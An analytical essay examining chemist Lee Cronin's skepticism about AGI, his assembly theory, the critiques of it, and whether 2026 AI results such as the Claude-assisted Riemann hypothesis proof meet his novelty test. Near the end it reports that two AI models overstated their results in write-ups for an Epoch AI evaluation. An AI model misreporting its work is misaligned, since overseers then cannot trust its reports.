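# Lee Cronin's skepticism about AGI and its timelines

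## Lee Cronin and what he has said about AGI

Lee Cronin, born in 1973, holds the Regius Chair of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow. He works on how life could have begun from non-living matter and on machines that carry out chemistry automatically. He is publicly skeptical of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most mental tasks. In interviews since 2023, he has argued that nobody knows what AGI is, that it is not close, and that today's computers will not produce it. He has said that it will arrive one day, on different hardware.

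Much of what Cronin says about AI draws on his work on the origin of life. He argues in *A new theory of matter may help explain life* that Darwin explained why some organisms are better adapted than others but left open where the capacity to evolve came from. His answer, developed with the astrobiologist Sara Walker, is assembly theory, a way of measuring how much selection it takes to produce an object.

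Cronin's laboratory built the "chemputer", a modular robot that takes a chemical procedure as code and makes the compound. His company, Chemify, uses the same approach to design and make molecules for drug companies and other industries. The University of Glasgow's *Chemify announces £36m of funding to digitise chemistry* dates the company to 2019, but Ranger's *How Chemify is building a bridge to digital chemistry* (2026) calls it a spin-out founded in 2022. According to Ranger, it raised $43 million in 2023 and over $50 million more in October 2025, a few months after opening an automated laboratory in Glasgow.

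AI is part of this work. Manufacturing Chemist's *Chemify founder publishes three papers validating Chemputation platform for automated drug discovery* (2026) covers research on AI-driven molecular discovery and on automated synthesis from published papers. Cronin's laboratory, the Cronin Group, also lists a paper on using large language models to check and run procedures from the scientific literature. So Cronin has used AI and does not dislike it. He has a commercial interest in it as a tool for chemists, but that is no reason to discount his arguments.

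### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Fortune (2025) defined it as "human-or-better intelligence", which blurs the distinction between AGI and superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people across most mental tasks. The dispute continued in autumn 2026, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* asked in its headline whether the company's GPT-6 Astra model had really demonstrated general intelligence.

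When Cronin talks about "AI", he usually means large language models and the systems that descend from them, such as GPT-6 Astra and those behind ChatGPT. Developers train a large language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. P(doom), another term that comes up in nearly every interview with him, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

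### The December 2023 interview

The fullest record of Cronin's views in his own words is a December 2023 conversation with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a long-form interview show. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Lee Cronin* covers more than three hours of conversation, about 45 minutes of it on AI. Cronin said that "AI doomers", his name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, were driving him mad, and that he calls AI "autonomous informatics" just to make people grumpy. He was open about the fact that some of what follows is provocation.

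Four separate claims come out of the conversation.

- Nobody knows what AGI is. Cronin said that "we have no conception of intelligence" and do not understand how the human brain does what it does. Later he put the question to himself, "What is AGI?", and answered that we don't know.
- AGI is not near. He did not expect it "anytime soon" and had seen no evidence of it. He gave no year.
- The present route is wrong. "I think we're not going to do it in this hardware," he said. Today's machines, in his view, lack the brain's ability to bring together information from every domain at once, and language models only rework what is already in their training data.
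- AGI will come. When Fridman pressed him, Cronin said he did not disagree: "we're going to get to AGI", and the open matters are when and on what hardware. This goes further than granting that AGI is possible in principle. It is a forecast, though one without a date.

Cronin said machine learning is "really good" and will only get better. His own team had trained a model on the electron densities of millions of molecules so that it could propose new molecules to fit a given pocket in a host, and a robot could then make them. But he refuses to apply the word "intelligence" to such systems, because he takes it to imply thinking and intention, which he doesn't believe they have.

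### Whether the claims fit together

Three of the claims are compatible, just as someone can believe that fusion power will come, that it will take a long time, and that the reactor designs now in favor will not deliver it. But if nobody knows what AGI is, as Cronin also claims, it is unclear how he can know that it isn't near. To say he has seen no evidence of AGI, he needs some idea of what that evidence would look like.

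A fair reply is that people can recognize something without having a theory of it, as they recognized fevers long before they knew what caused them. Cronin has examples to go by. He said that the only AGIs in the universe are products of evolution, which uses "artificial" loosely but makes clear that human beings are his standard. He also told Fridman that he would be persuaded by a system that produced something he could not have predicted even with a full record of its past. So "no conception of intelligence" is best read as "no theory of intelligence". On that reading, his doubt about timing is ordinary skepticism from someone who could recognize AGI but had not seen it.

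That evidence was a judgment on the systems of December 2023, though, so it has to be reconsidered with each new generation of models. And because "anytime soon" doesn't specify a year, no particular year can prove the claim wrong.

Cronin's claim about hardware is harder to defend. An engineer can rule out a wooden bridge across a wide river because she knows the load and the strength of wood. To rule out present computers in the same way, Cronin would need to know what intelligence requires, and he says that nobody does. Not knowing how the brain works is no reason either to expect intelligence from silicon chips or to rule it out. His other reasons, drawn from chemistry and evolution, have to be judged separately, and the appeal to ignorance weakens them if anything. Cronin partly conceded the point in the interview. He noted that some people think the creative leaps he credits to human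 minds are simply what happens when a system trains across enough domains. He said that may be true, and "I may be completely wrong."

Cronin's view would be easier to defend if he said only that nobody has yet shown that present hardware can achieve AGI.

His P(doom) has a more serious version of the same problem. Cronin told Fridman that we do not know the probability of AGI, because we have no mechanism for it. About two minutes later he put the chance of "AGI doom" at 0%. Not knowing the probability of AGI does not justify a zero chance of doom, and he cannot defend the zero by saying AGI will never arrive, because he went on to say that it will.

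Cronin's argument rests on two further claims: that intentions come only from the people who build and prompt a system, and that there is no reason to expect machines to be more intelligent than their makers. He distinguished intelligence from capability, noting that a chess computer beats everybody at chess but nobody calls it superintelligent. Fridman answered that a dangerous system need not be smart in every way, as long as it is very capable in a few and controls something that matters, such as a power grid. Cronin agreed that we have to think about unintended consequences. But he objected to the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips converts the whole world into them, because there isn't enough energy or material for it.

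That objection may well be right about paperclips, but it doesn't address the power grid. Once Cronin accepts that capable machines can do serious damage by accident, whether or not we call them intelligent, he can argue that the risk is low, but it is hard to see how he can argue that it is zero.

### The record since then

The later record is thinner, and much of it is in other people's words.

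On October 30, 2024, Cronin debated Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a show about the risk of extinction from AI. The description of *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) contrasts Cronin's claims about the limits of AI with Shapira's claims about superintelligent AGI. The chapter titles include P(doom), "Agency and Intent", "The Limits of AI Creativity" and "Superintelligence: Fact or Fiction?" Most of these topics also came up in the Fridman interview, but a chapter on the future of human jobs is new. Because the titles list only topics, they don't show whether Cronin's views had changed.

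A Twitter post by Cronin from around March 2025 is more informative, even in fragments. 4gravitons' *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025), a physics blog entry, quotes him as insisting that AI "cannot in principle" do science because it "is not autonomous" and "does not come up with its own problems to solve". The blogger did not know the post's context and declined to say what Cronin had meant, but worked through several possible meanings of such a claim.

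The claim that AI cannot do science "in principle" is much stronger than a claim about timing or hardware. If AGI is a machine that can do most of what human minds do, the claim seems to imply that AGI can never come, yet Cronin said in 2023 that it would. The two statements are compatible only if "AI" in the post means the present kind of software.

The blogger's reply disputes the argument from autonomy. A simple second program can make a language model act on its own by prompting it for an action, carrying that out, reporting the result and prompting it again. Cronin might answer that a person set up the loop and chose the goal, so the model is still solving that person's problem. But if whoever starts a process owns all the purposes that come out of it, then a physicist whose parents filled her childhood with physics is not autonomous, and neither is any scientist whose research is funded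 by taxpayers.

This is fair to Cronin, because he had made the argument that the blogger anticipates. When Fridman asked why one couldn't start a language model talking and let it run, Cronin replied that the initial conditions came from someone starting it, so the intention came from outside. But the same argument would apply to a thinking machine grown from chemicals in a Glasgow laboratory, the sort of hardware he has hopes for, because someone would have started that too. To keep his forecast that AGI will come, he needs some other difference between a chatbot and a mind.

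In July 2025, Cronin appeared in two parts on the actor Mayim Bialik's podcast. According to the producers' description, Bialik Breakdown's *Aliens, AI & the Truth About Creating Life in A Lab* (2025) discusses how powerful institutions may already be using AI for dangerous and even covert purposes, and why Cronin thinks we should rethink our fear of it. If the description is accurate, his concerns about human misuse of AI extend to institutions, but his attitude to the machines themselves has not changed.

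Cronin was also a guest on Robinson's Podcast in November 2025, January 2026 and March 2026, the last time together with Walker.

The bluntest line now attached to Cronin's name, that AGI is a fantasy, followed a January 2026 interview with the YouTube hosts Wes Roth and Dylan Curious. It comes from the headline of Natural20's *Why AGI Is a Fantasy*, an issue of Roth's newsletter, but the summary underneath has Cronin saying that *superintelligent* AGI is a fantasy with no mechanism. The missing word matters because he already doubted superintelligence in 2023, whereas calling AGI itself a fantasy would reverse what he told Fridman. Only a statement of his own could establish that reversal. According to the same summary, Cronin thinks that true intelligence evolves out of life's struggle to persist. This may be the difference he needs between a chatbot and a mind: living things have purposes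 because they have to keep themselves going, whoever or whatever started them.

Cronin's latest statement is a post on X, reported around the end of August 2026, in which he is said to describe AI systems as tools without intelligence. If that report is accurate, the post repeats his 2023 position after nearly three years of new models. It describes what AI systems are and leaves open what a later machine on other hardware could become.

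### The harms he accepts

Cronin still worries about AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, while attacking the doomers, he said he wanted to go on the record as worried about fake data and fake users. "I want authentic people, authentic data," he said. Near the end of the conversation, he again said that the lack of authenticated human users troubles him now. He also warned about people using machine learning to manipulate others, and said that those who intend to do bad things with these tools can do them, a risk he thinks we should not let go.

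His model for dealing with this was the control of chemical and biological weapons, where he sees a consensus that certain things are bad and we shouldn't do them. He thought social media had already had a "pretty disastrous effect" at some level. He also offered, without evidence, what he called a pet theory that technology companies talk up the distant dangers of AI to cover for the damage they have done to teenagers.

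Cronin told Fridman that regulating AI is "nonsensical" and asked why anyone would regulate Excel. But some minutes later he said he was happy to accept regulation of the systems he builds himself, so that people with bad intentions could not misuse them. Perhaps he objects to rules on the technology and accepts rules on what people do with it, which would follow from his view that all the intentions are human, though he did not say so. He also said that some people who don't themselves believe in AI doom use the fear of it to push for regulation, and that such regulation stops people from generating knowledge.

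## The theoretical case for evolution, chemistry and embodiment

Cronin expects AGI to come from hardware unlike today's chips, and most of his reasons are based on assembly theory. He and his collaborators devised the theory to recognize the products of life, including life on other planets that might share none of our chemistry.

### How assembly theory works

*Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, including Cronin and Walker, 2023) applies the theory to any object that is finite, distinguishable, lasting and breakable. The central quantity is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build the object from its basic parts. A builder may reuse anything already made along the way without counting the steps to make it again.

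Words make the easiest examples. In the version for strings of letters, which *Templated Assembly Theory* (2026) describes, the only permitted move is to join two pieces end to end. ABRACADABRA then takes seven joins:

1. A + B makes AB.
2. AB + R makes ABR.
3. ABR + A makes ABRA.
4. ABRA + C makes ABRAC.
5. ABRAC + A makes ABRACA.
6. ABRACA + D makes ABRACAD.
7. ABRACAD + ABRA makes ABRACADABRA.

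The last step adds four letters at once because ABRA already exists. Without reuse, every letter after the first needs its own join, so the eleven letters need ten joins.

Size alone adds little to the score. Joining A to A, then AA to AA, and so on doubles the string each time, so ten joins make a string of 1,024 As. For the same reason, a long chain molecule with one repeating unit can score lower than a small irregular molecule.

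The index is a minimum, and the object's real history may have been longer. Sharma and colleagues use the minimum because the real history is usually unknown and a lower bound is the cautious choice.

A high index doesn't prove that selection was at work, since a complicated object could turn up once by accident. Finding many identical copies of it is another matter, because something must be making them. Sharma and colleagues therefore combine the index with the copy number:

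$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}\left(\frac{n_i-1}{N_T}\right)$$

*A*, the "assembly", is meant to be the total amount of selection needed to produce a collection of objects. The collection contains *N* types of object, and each type adds one term to the sum. For type *i*, *a_i* is the assembly index and *n_i* is the number of copies. *N_T* is the total number of objects, copies included, and *e* is Euler's number, about 2.718.

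Take a bag of 100 strings, some of which are AB (index 1) or ABRACADABRA (index 7). Their contributions to *A* depend on how many of each there are:

| Copies in the bag | AB adds | ABRACADABRA adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 537 |

A single copy adds nothing, however large the exponential, because *n_i* − 1 is zero. With a second ABRACADABRA, the term becomes *e*⁷ × 1/100, or about 11.

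Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, turn the same idea into a limit on what can appear without selection. Each join opens up further possible joins, so the possibilities multiply while the supply of matter stays fixed. If the objects spread evenly over all the possibilities, the highest index that an instrument could still detect is

$$a_M=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(N_T/M)}{\ln(1+b)}\right\rfloor-1$$

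where *M* is the number of copies the instrument needs and *b* is the number of new structures that one join can reach. With 10²³ objects, an instrument that needs a million copies, and *b* = 9 (figures chosen for easy arithmetic), the limit is 16. The even spread is a strong assumption, since ordinary chemistry favors some products over others with no life involved.

Cronin and Walker use Taxol, a molecule from the bark of the Pacific yew, as an example of an object that needs selection. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible molecules of up to roughly its size, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Yet a gram of yew bark holds about 10¹⁶ copies of Taxol. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments so far have found molecules with an assembly index above 15 only in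 samples from living things.

Sharma and colleagues state that they do not model the functional differences that selection might act on. In the equation, an enzyme and a useless molecule with the same index and copy number add the same amount to *A*. Intelligence depends on what a thing can do, so *A* alone can't show whether something is intelligent, and any conclusion about AGI needs further premises.

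### From selection to intelligence

Cronin supplied those premises in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, though not as one continuous argument. He described selection as the creative force in the universe and said it acted on molecules before biology existed. In his account, intelligence came late, after the origin of life, multicellular bodies, movement and senses, in that order. An animal that could see things coming, remember the past and imagine the future could then "do something amazing". This happened in a wet brain, which in humans runs on about 20 watts. He said that the only known general intelligences "are produced by evolution" and that he knows of one way to embody intelligence, "in chemistry and human brains".

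This account of how human intelligence arose is hard to fault, but it doesn't follow that intelligence has to arise the same way everywhere. Four centuries ago, only evolved creatures were known to be able to add up a column of figures, and then people built calculating machines. The known cases of general intelligence also aren't independent, because they all descend from the same origin of life on Earth. They show that one route worked, but we can learn very little from them about how many others there are.

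Cronin made a similar argument against Eric Drexler, who proposed self-replicating machines built atom by atom. Cronin said that the only working molecular nanotechnology we know of is a product of evolution. But he also gave physical reasons, arguing that such machines would lack the resources and precision they need. His argument against Drexler depends on those reasons, whether or not they are correct, and he needs comparable ones for AGI.

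Cronin could answer that calculators don't count against him because evolved creatures built them. His own theory suggests that answer. He told Fridman that a line of construction runs from the last common ancestor of all life to "computers and cultures and language". Sharma and colleagues point to transistors as a shared part of the history of many modern technologies, and they expect the theory to extend to computer programs and human languages. Kempes and colleagues write that the evolution of life is the only process known to build universal computers, which are machines that can run any program.

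If a calculator is a product of evolution in this sense, though, so are a microprocessor and a language model trained on human writing. The term then excludes nothing that evolved beings make, including an AGI running on ordinary chips. Cronin can restrict the term to things that evolved directly, as brains did, but then he has a single lineage as evidence and no argument that direct evolution is the only way to produce intelligence.

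*The Physics of Causation*, Walker's joint paper with Cronin, points toward the broader use. It describes intelligent and technological forms as derivatives of life, and ranks the emergence of biology from geochemistry and of technology from biology as the two most significant transitions in evolution on Earth. In the paper's terms, any object too complex to form without selection is either alive or a product of life. Chips and brains both qualify, which doesn't make a chip intelligent but gives no reason to think it is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent. The paper leaves more room for digital minds than Cronin's interviews do.

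Training causes a further difficulty. Cronin and Walker define selection, in the general sense, as reducing a set of options to those that persist, and Kempes and colleagues extend it to simple differences in reaction rates. A training run starts with a network whose internal settings are close to random, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and repeatedly adjusts the settings to improve its predictions. Developers then copy the version they like onto many machines and drop the others. This isn't Darwinian evolution, since there is usually no population of variants that reproduce, but it is hard to exclude training from a definition of selection that includes one chemical reaction outpacing another.

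Cronin's better reply would be that training selects for a target people chose in advance, whereas evolution has no target and keeps creating new problems. Sharma and colleagues expect open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new things, only where discovery and copying happen at similar speeds. If discovery is much faster, the result is a tar of molecules with too few copies of each to identify. If copying is much faster, simple things accumulate and little new appears.

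An ordinary training run does differ in this way, and general intelligence may need an open-ended process. But those two speeds are not specific to chemistry. Researchers can run an evolving population on a computer, though experiments would have to show whether it would get far enough.

### Wet brains and Chem Machina

Cronin's direct case for wet hardware rests partly on energy use. He called the brain the most compact computing unit in the universe and contrasted its 20 watts with the thousands that a ChatGPT cluster needs. But energy use affects what a system costs to run, not whether it can work. The comparison is also uneven, because a cluster answers many people at once. At most, the brain shows that much more efficient computing is possible, which is a good reason to look for it.

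On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Cronin told a family story to illustrate how brains combine information across domains. He called his nephew Bill "Billy", which Bill dislikes, and Bill called him Leroy in return, without any training in that kind of joke. Fridman expected future language models to be able to do this too. Either way, the story describes an ability that could be tested in a machine, but it gives no reason why the machine would have to be biological or chemical.

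Cronin's project to build a chemical alternative is called Chem Machina, a pun on *Ex Machina*, a film about an embodied AGI. He wants to engineer a gel into reprogrammable hybrid hardware. He thinks it would process far more information than today's machines, draw on knowledge from different domains, and train models "billions of times cheaper". He gave Fridman no measurements and said only that he thinks he knows how to do it.

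Fridman had introduced the project as a way to get conscious AI soon, but Cronin said he is "never going to make an intelligence" in it, because it has no neurons and no glial cells, which support neurons. He also acknowledged that his attachment to chemical systems might only be a chemist being "boring and predictable".

This admission weakens his argument considerably. If a programmable chemical system would still not be intelligent because it lacks brain cells, then being chemical is not enough. Intelligence must depend on something about how brain cells work together, and he has not shown that silicon can't do the same. Besides, if the gel's main advantage is that it trains models more cheaply, it is a better computer for the kind of software he says is not intelligent.

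Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, make a stronger case for learning from living things. They define intelligence as achieving a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. One of their examples is a tadpole with eyes grafted onto its tail. The eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpole can use them to learn without further evolution.

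Pezzulo and Levin trace this flexibility to the parts of living bodies, which act on their own at every scale, assemble themselves, and keep rebuilding their abilities. They think current AI makes too little use of such principles. Levin's laboratory has funding from a company that hopes to work in bio-inspired AI.

But they offer these principles to engineers to build into artificial systems. A robot that repaired itself and coped when someone moved its camera to its back would follow their advice, whatever its processors were made of. So a body may well help a machine become intelligent, but Cronin's conclusion about hardware wouldn't follow from that.

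### Where a machine's intentions come from

Cronin claimed that a model's intentions belong to the people who build and prompt it. He concluded that it is a "category error" to say that AI systems make decisions, and that they don't reason either, since reasoning requires intention.

This is a mistake, because an agent can have an aim without being its original source. Suppose a manager sends an employee to make a delivery, and the employee finds the usual road closed. She is reasoning when she works out another route, even though the errand was her manager's idea.

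One chapter of Cronin's Doom Debates appearance is titled "RescueBot's Intent vs. a Clock's". His argument depends only on where a machine's purpose came from, so it can't be used to distinguish the two, because people build both for a purpose. But a clock keeps turning its hands whether or not it shows the right time, while a rescue robot that finds the stairs blocked might turn back and try a window. By the definition Pezzulo and Levin use, the robot shows some intelligence because it varies its means to reach a goal, regardless of who set the goal.

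Cronin's argument for free will, if correct, would apply to computers as well as people, so he could not use it to show that only people have free will. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he tied free will to the idea that the future is not fixed. He argued that a finite object such as a golf ball cannot store its own position to infinite precision, so starting conditions never fully determine what happens next. The same would be true of computers, which are also finite objects.

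Randomness doesn't separate people from machines either. Cronin partly accepted an objection from Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, that acting at random is not the same as acting freely. He proposed "constrained opportunity" instead, and said he was making this up as he went along. He could point out that brains have plenty of physical noise, which engineers design digital chips to suppress. That would be a difference in hardware, but he would still have to show that the noise helps to produce intentions.

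The struggle to persist, which appeared in the summary of his January 2026 interview, looks like the most promising difference for Cronin's argument. His account of selection gives the idea some support. He told Fridman that a rock can sit on a mountainside for 4 billion years without any very advanced selection. Selection becomes interesting when a process keeps destroying objects and making them again. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so things can go well or badly for it. A language model's stored weights are more like the rock, because nothing bad happens to them if nobody uses them for a year.

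This could explain why animals care about anything. But AGI usually refers to what a machine can do, and it isn't obvious that a machine must care about its own survival to prove a theorem or plan a rescue. The idea also doesn't favor gels over chips, because a robot that had to find its own power and repair itself would have something at stake too.

### The compression dispute

Hector Zenil and colleagues reject assembly theory on mathematical grounds, arguing that the assembly index adds nothing to measures computer scientists already had. Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression programs shorten a file by replacing a repeated stretch with a reference to its earlier appearance. The assembly index similarly counts the second ABRA in ABRACADABRA as one join instead of four.

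*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) treats the assembly index as a rough estimate of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) goes further, arguing that even Shannon entropy, which in its simplest form depends only on how often each letter occurs, matches or beats the index at the tasks the index was proposed for.

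Kempes and colleagues, who include Cronin and Walker, answer with the strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc. Both contain the same letters in the same numbers, so their letter entropy is identical, but the first takes four joins to build and the second takes five. They also prove that finding a string's assembly index is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as strings get longer. The standard compression methods are fast, so the two calculations can't be equivalent unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. They concede that the index may be equivalent to some slow, optimal form of compression, but say this wouldn't matter because chemists can measure the index in real molecules and the theory is about how objects form.

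Their reply shows that the index is not identical to entropy or to the usual compression methods. This doesn't settle the practical complaint, because a different measure isn't necessarily a more useful one. Only comparisons on real samples can show whether the index detects life better than simpler measures.

In *Assembly Theory*, Jaeger (2024) takes a position between the two camps. He finds merit in the theory but says it provides no new explanation of evolution or natural selection. For AGI, this is the more damaging criticism, because Cronin needs to explain how selection produces intelligence and why only some materials will do, and a measure of how much selection took place can't explain either.

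If Zenil and colleagues are entirely right, Cronin loses a new way of measuring selection, and his views on AI lose any authority they gained from it. His claim about AGI would be almost unaffected, because he argues from the facts that human intelligence evolved, brains run on very little power, and people write the prompts, none of which depends on the assembly index. Experiments could also confirm everything assembly theory predicts about molecules without making it any more likely that AGI needs different hardware.

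## His test of novelty and what AI systems have done

Cronin's argument from evolution doesn't provide a way to check a machine for intelligence, but he offered a test on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He said that if a system produced something "truly novel" that he could not predict, even with a "full audit trail from the past", "then I'll be sold." He would apply the same standard to humans and chatbots. Some of what AI systems have done since then bears directly on the test.

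### Mining the past

Cronin complains that with language models "we are mining the past", whereas the human brain appears to mine the future. He uses "novelty" to mean a new configuration that the past does not predict. He thinks models only interpolate between examples in their training data.

Cronin borrowed an illustration from the physicist David Deutsch. A farmer feeds a chicken every day, and the chicken is always delighted to see him, until he wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of data, and its expectation of food was right on every day except the last. But it had no explanation of why the farmer was feeding it. Cronin thinks language models likewise have plenty of data but no explanations.

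Cronin's own example was a model trained on all the primes between 0 and 1,000. He said that the model doesn't know what a prime number is, that it may occasionally guess, and that it will never produce anything outside its dataset. He said he could show on the back of a piece of paper why true novelty is impossible for these systems, but he didn't go beyond the primes example.

The first prime above 1,000 is 1009. A model that has only memorized the list has no basis for identifying it. A model that has learned that every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 will accept 1009, but it will also wrongly accept 1001 (7 × 11 × 13), 1003 (17 × 59) and 1007 (19 × 53). A short program can prove that 1009 is prime by checking that none of the eleven primes up to 31 divides it evenly. It doesn't need to check larger primes, because two factors that were both larger than 31 would multiply to at least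 32 × 32, or 1,024.

A model trained on the primes below 1,000 may well fail at 1009, depending on whether it has learned the list, a pattern in their last digits or the rule. Cronin needed to show that every model must fail in this way, but his example shows only that it is possible.

Fridman replied that he didn't see why a model couldn't generate an algorithm for finding primes, and then algorithms that generate algorithms, until the result looked a lot like human reasoning. Cronin said again that he could show it on paper, then moved on to what reasoning is. A few minutes later, he claimed that everything a model produces comes from its training set, which would answer Fridman's point. This is true of trial division, since any introduction to number theory explains it.

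But almost everyone who can test whether 1009 is prime didn't invent the method either, and we don't conclude that they have no idea what a prime is. The rejoinder does narrow the question, because writing a program for a known method is weak evidence of novelty. Cronin's test therefore has to be about methods and results that nobody had written down.

### Cronin's own model

Cronin had some evidence on this from his own laboratory. His team built a model that proposes molecules to fit a given pocket. It turns random noise into a cloud of electron density that sticks to the pocket without overlapping it. A second model then converts the cloud into a string of letters that stands for a molecule.

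Each training example required a quantum-mechanical calculation, which takes a great deal of computing for large molecules. The team therefore trained the model on molecules with up to nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) and wondered whether it could generate larger ones. It began to generate molecules with twelve heavy atoms. "They look pretty good," Cronin told Fridman, and he was happy to accept these hallucinations.

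The setup is the same as in the prime-number example, but the result is the opposite. The team trained a model within a limit, and the model did well beyond that limit. About ten minutes earlier, Cronin had said that this never happens.

He conceded that machine learning systems "can generate new entities" but said it remained to be seen how novel those entities are. He said his team's molecules were new to the team but not truly novel, because the host constrained them. This reasoning is odd, because a chemist who designs a drug to fit a protein works under the same constraint, and nobody thinks her molecule is less new because it fits. If constraints ruled out novelty, no answer to a set problem could be novel, whoever found it.

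He could have given a better reason, which is that twelve atoms is close to nine and molecules of both sizes follow the same bonding rules. The model's extrapolation was modest. It is enough to refute "never" but probably not enough to impress anyone looking for a large advance.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The leap, if there has been one, also concerns prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function,

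$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}$$

extended to complex values of *s* for which the sum itself doesn't settle down. The places where the function equals zero govern how irregularly the primes are spread. Riemann proposed that every zero whose real part lies between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would keep the irregularity as small as it can be.

The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checking programs had accepted it by the next day, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

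Claude also had no finished proof to copy. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that the draft takes a different approach and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

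In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says of the proof that he had a plan to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the right full-scale setting for them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His one example starts from an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over something is zero at a single point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million.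 Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims made for AI, thinks that current AI could not have done this alone and that Alpöge's guidance over several months was essential. He is probably right about this proof. But Cronin's test requires a system to produce something novel, whether or not it works alone, and on Alpöge's account the √*X* chain came from Claude. Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude because he works for the company that makes it, but he also had a good reason to keep the credit for himself, since the Riemann Hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics.

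An earlier result involved less human mathematics. In August 2026, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found another result about the zeta function. Anthropic describes it as an unintended by-product that extends mathematicians' ideas. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner, of Anthropic, posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

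The depth of the November proof's novelty is harder to judge. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released no readable paper. Alpöge first gave the proof's length as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. A much shorter Lean version, of 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25, so some of the original length was unnecessary.

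Cronin's test is also about prediction, and there is a little evidence from people who tried to predict such results. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams, and expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include Riemann, by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Claude itself, asked about a 40-day window, gave odds of 0.05%.

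These forecasts were about the date of a proof, so they are only a rough proxy for what Cronin had in mind. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the conclusion surprised nobody. But if the experts who best knew the earlier work were wrong about when a proof would come, it is hard to believe they could have described its approach in advance.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The phrase refers to a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself, and this self-play is a problem for the idea that AI only mines the past. Developers now train language models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable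 answers, so the models learn from work that no human wrote. Cronin also complained to Fridman that people correct the models all the time, which he called cheating, but a program that checks proofs can correct a model without being given the answer in advance.

### Other discoveries, and a failure

On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) counts it among the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture was that the shortest path between two corners of a many-dimensional solid, traveling along its edges, never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of dimensions and faces. As with the Riemann hypothesis, people had posed the question, but this time the answer was that the conjecture is false. Lean checked this proof too.

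HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. The reviewers had the same published record as Claude and much more time, so the attack was not obvious from that record.

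The best recent evidence for Cronin's view comes from AI research. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. In their write-ups, both models overstated what they had done. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, as Cronin would predict, since he expects models to do badly when they haven't already seen the answer.

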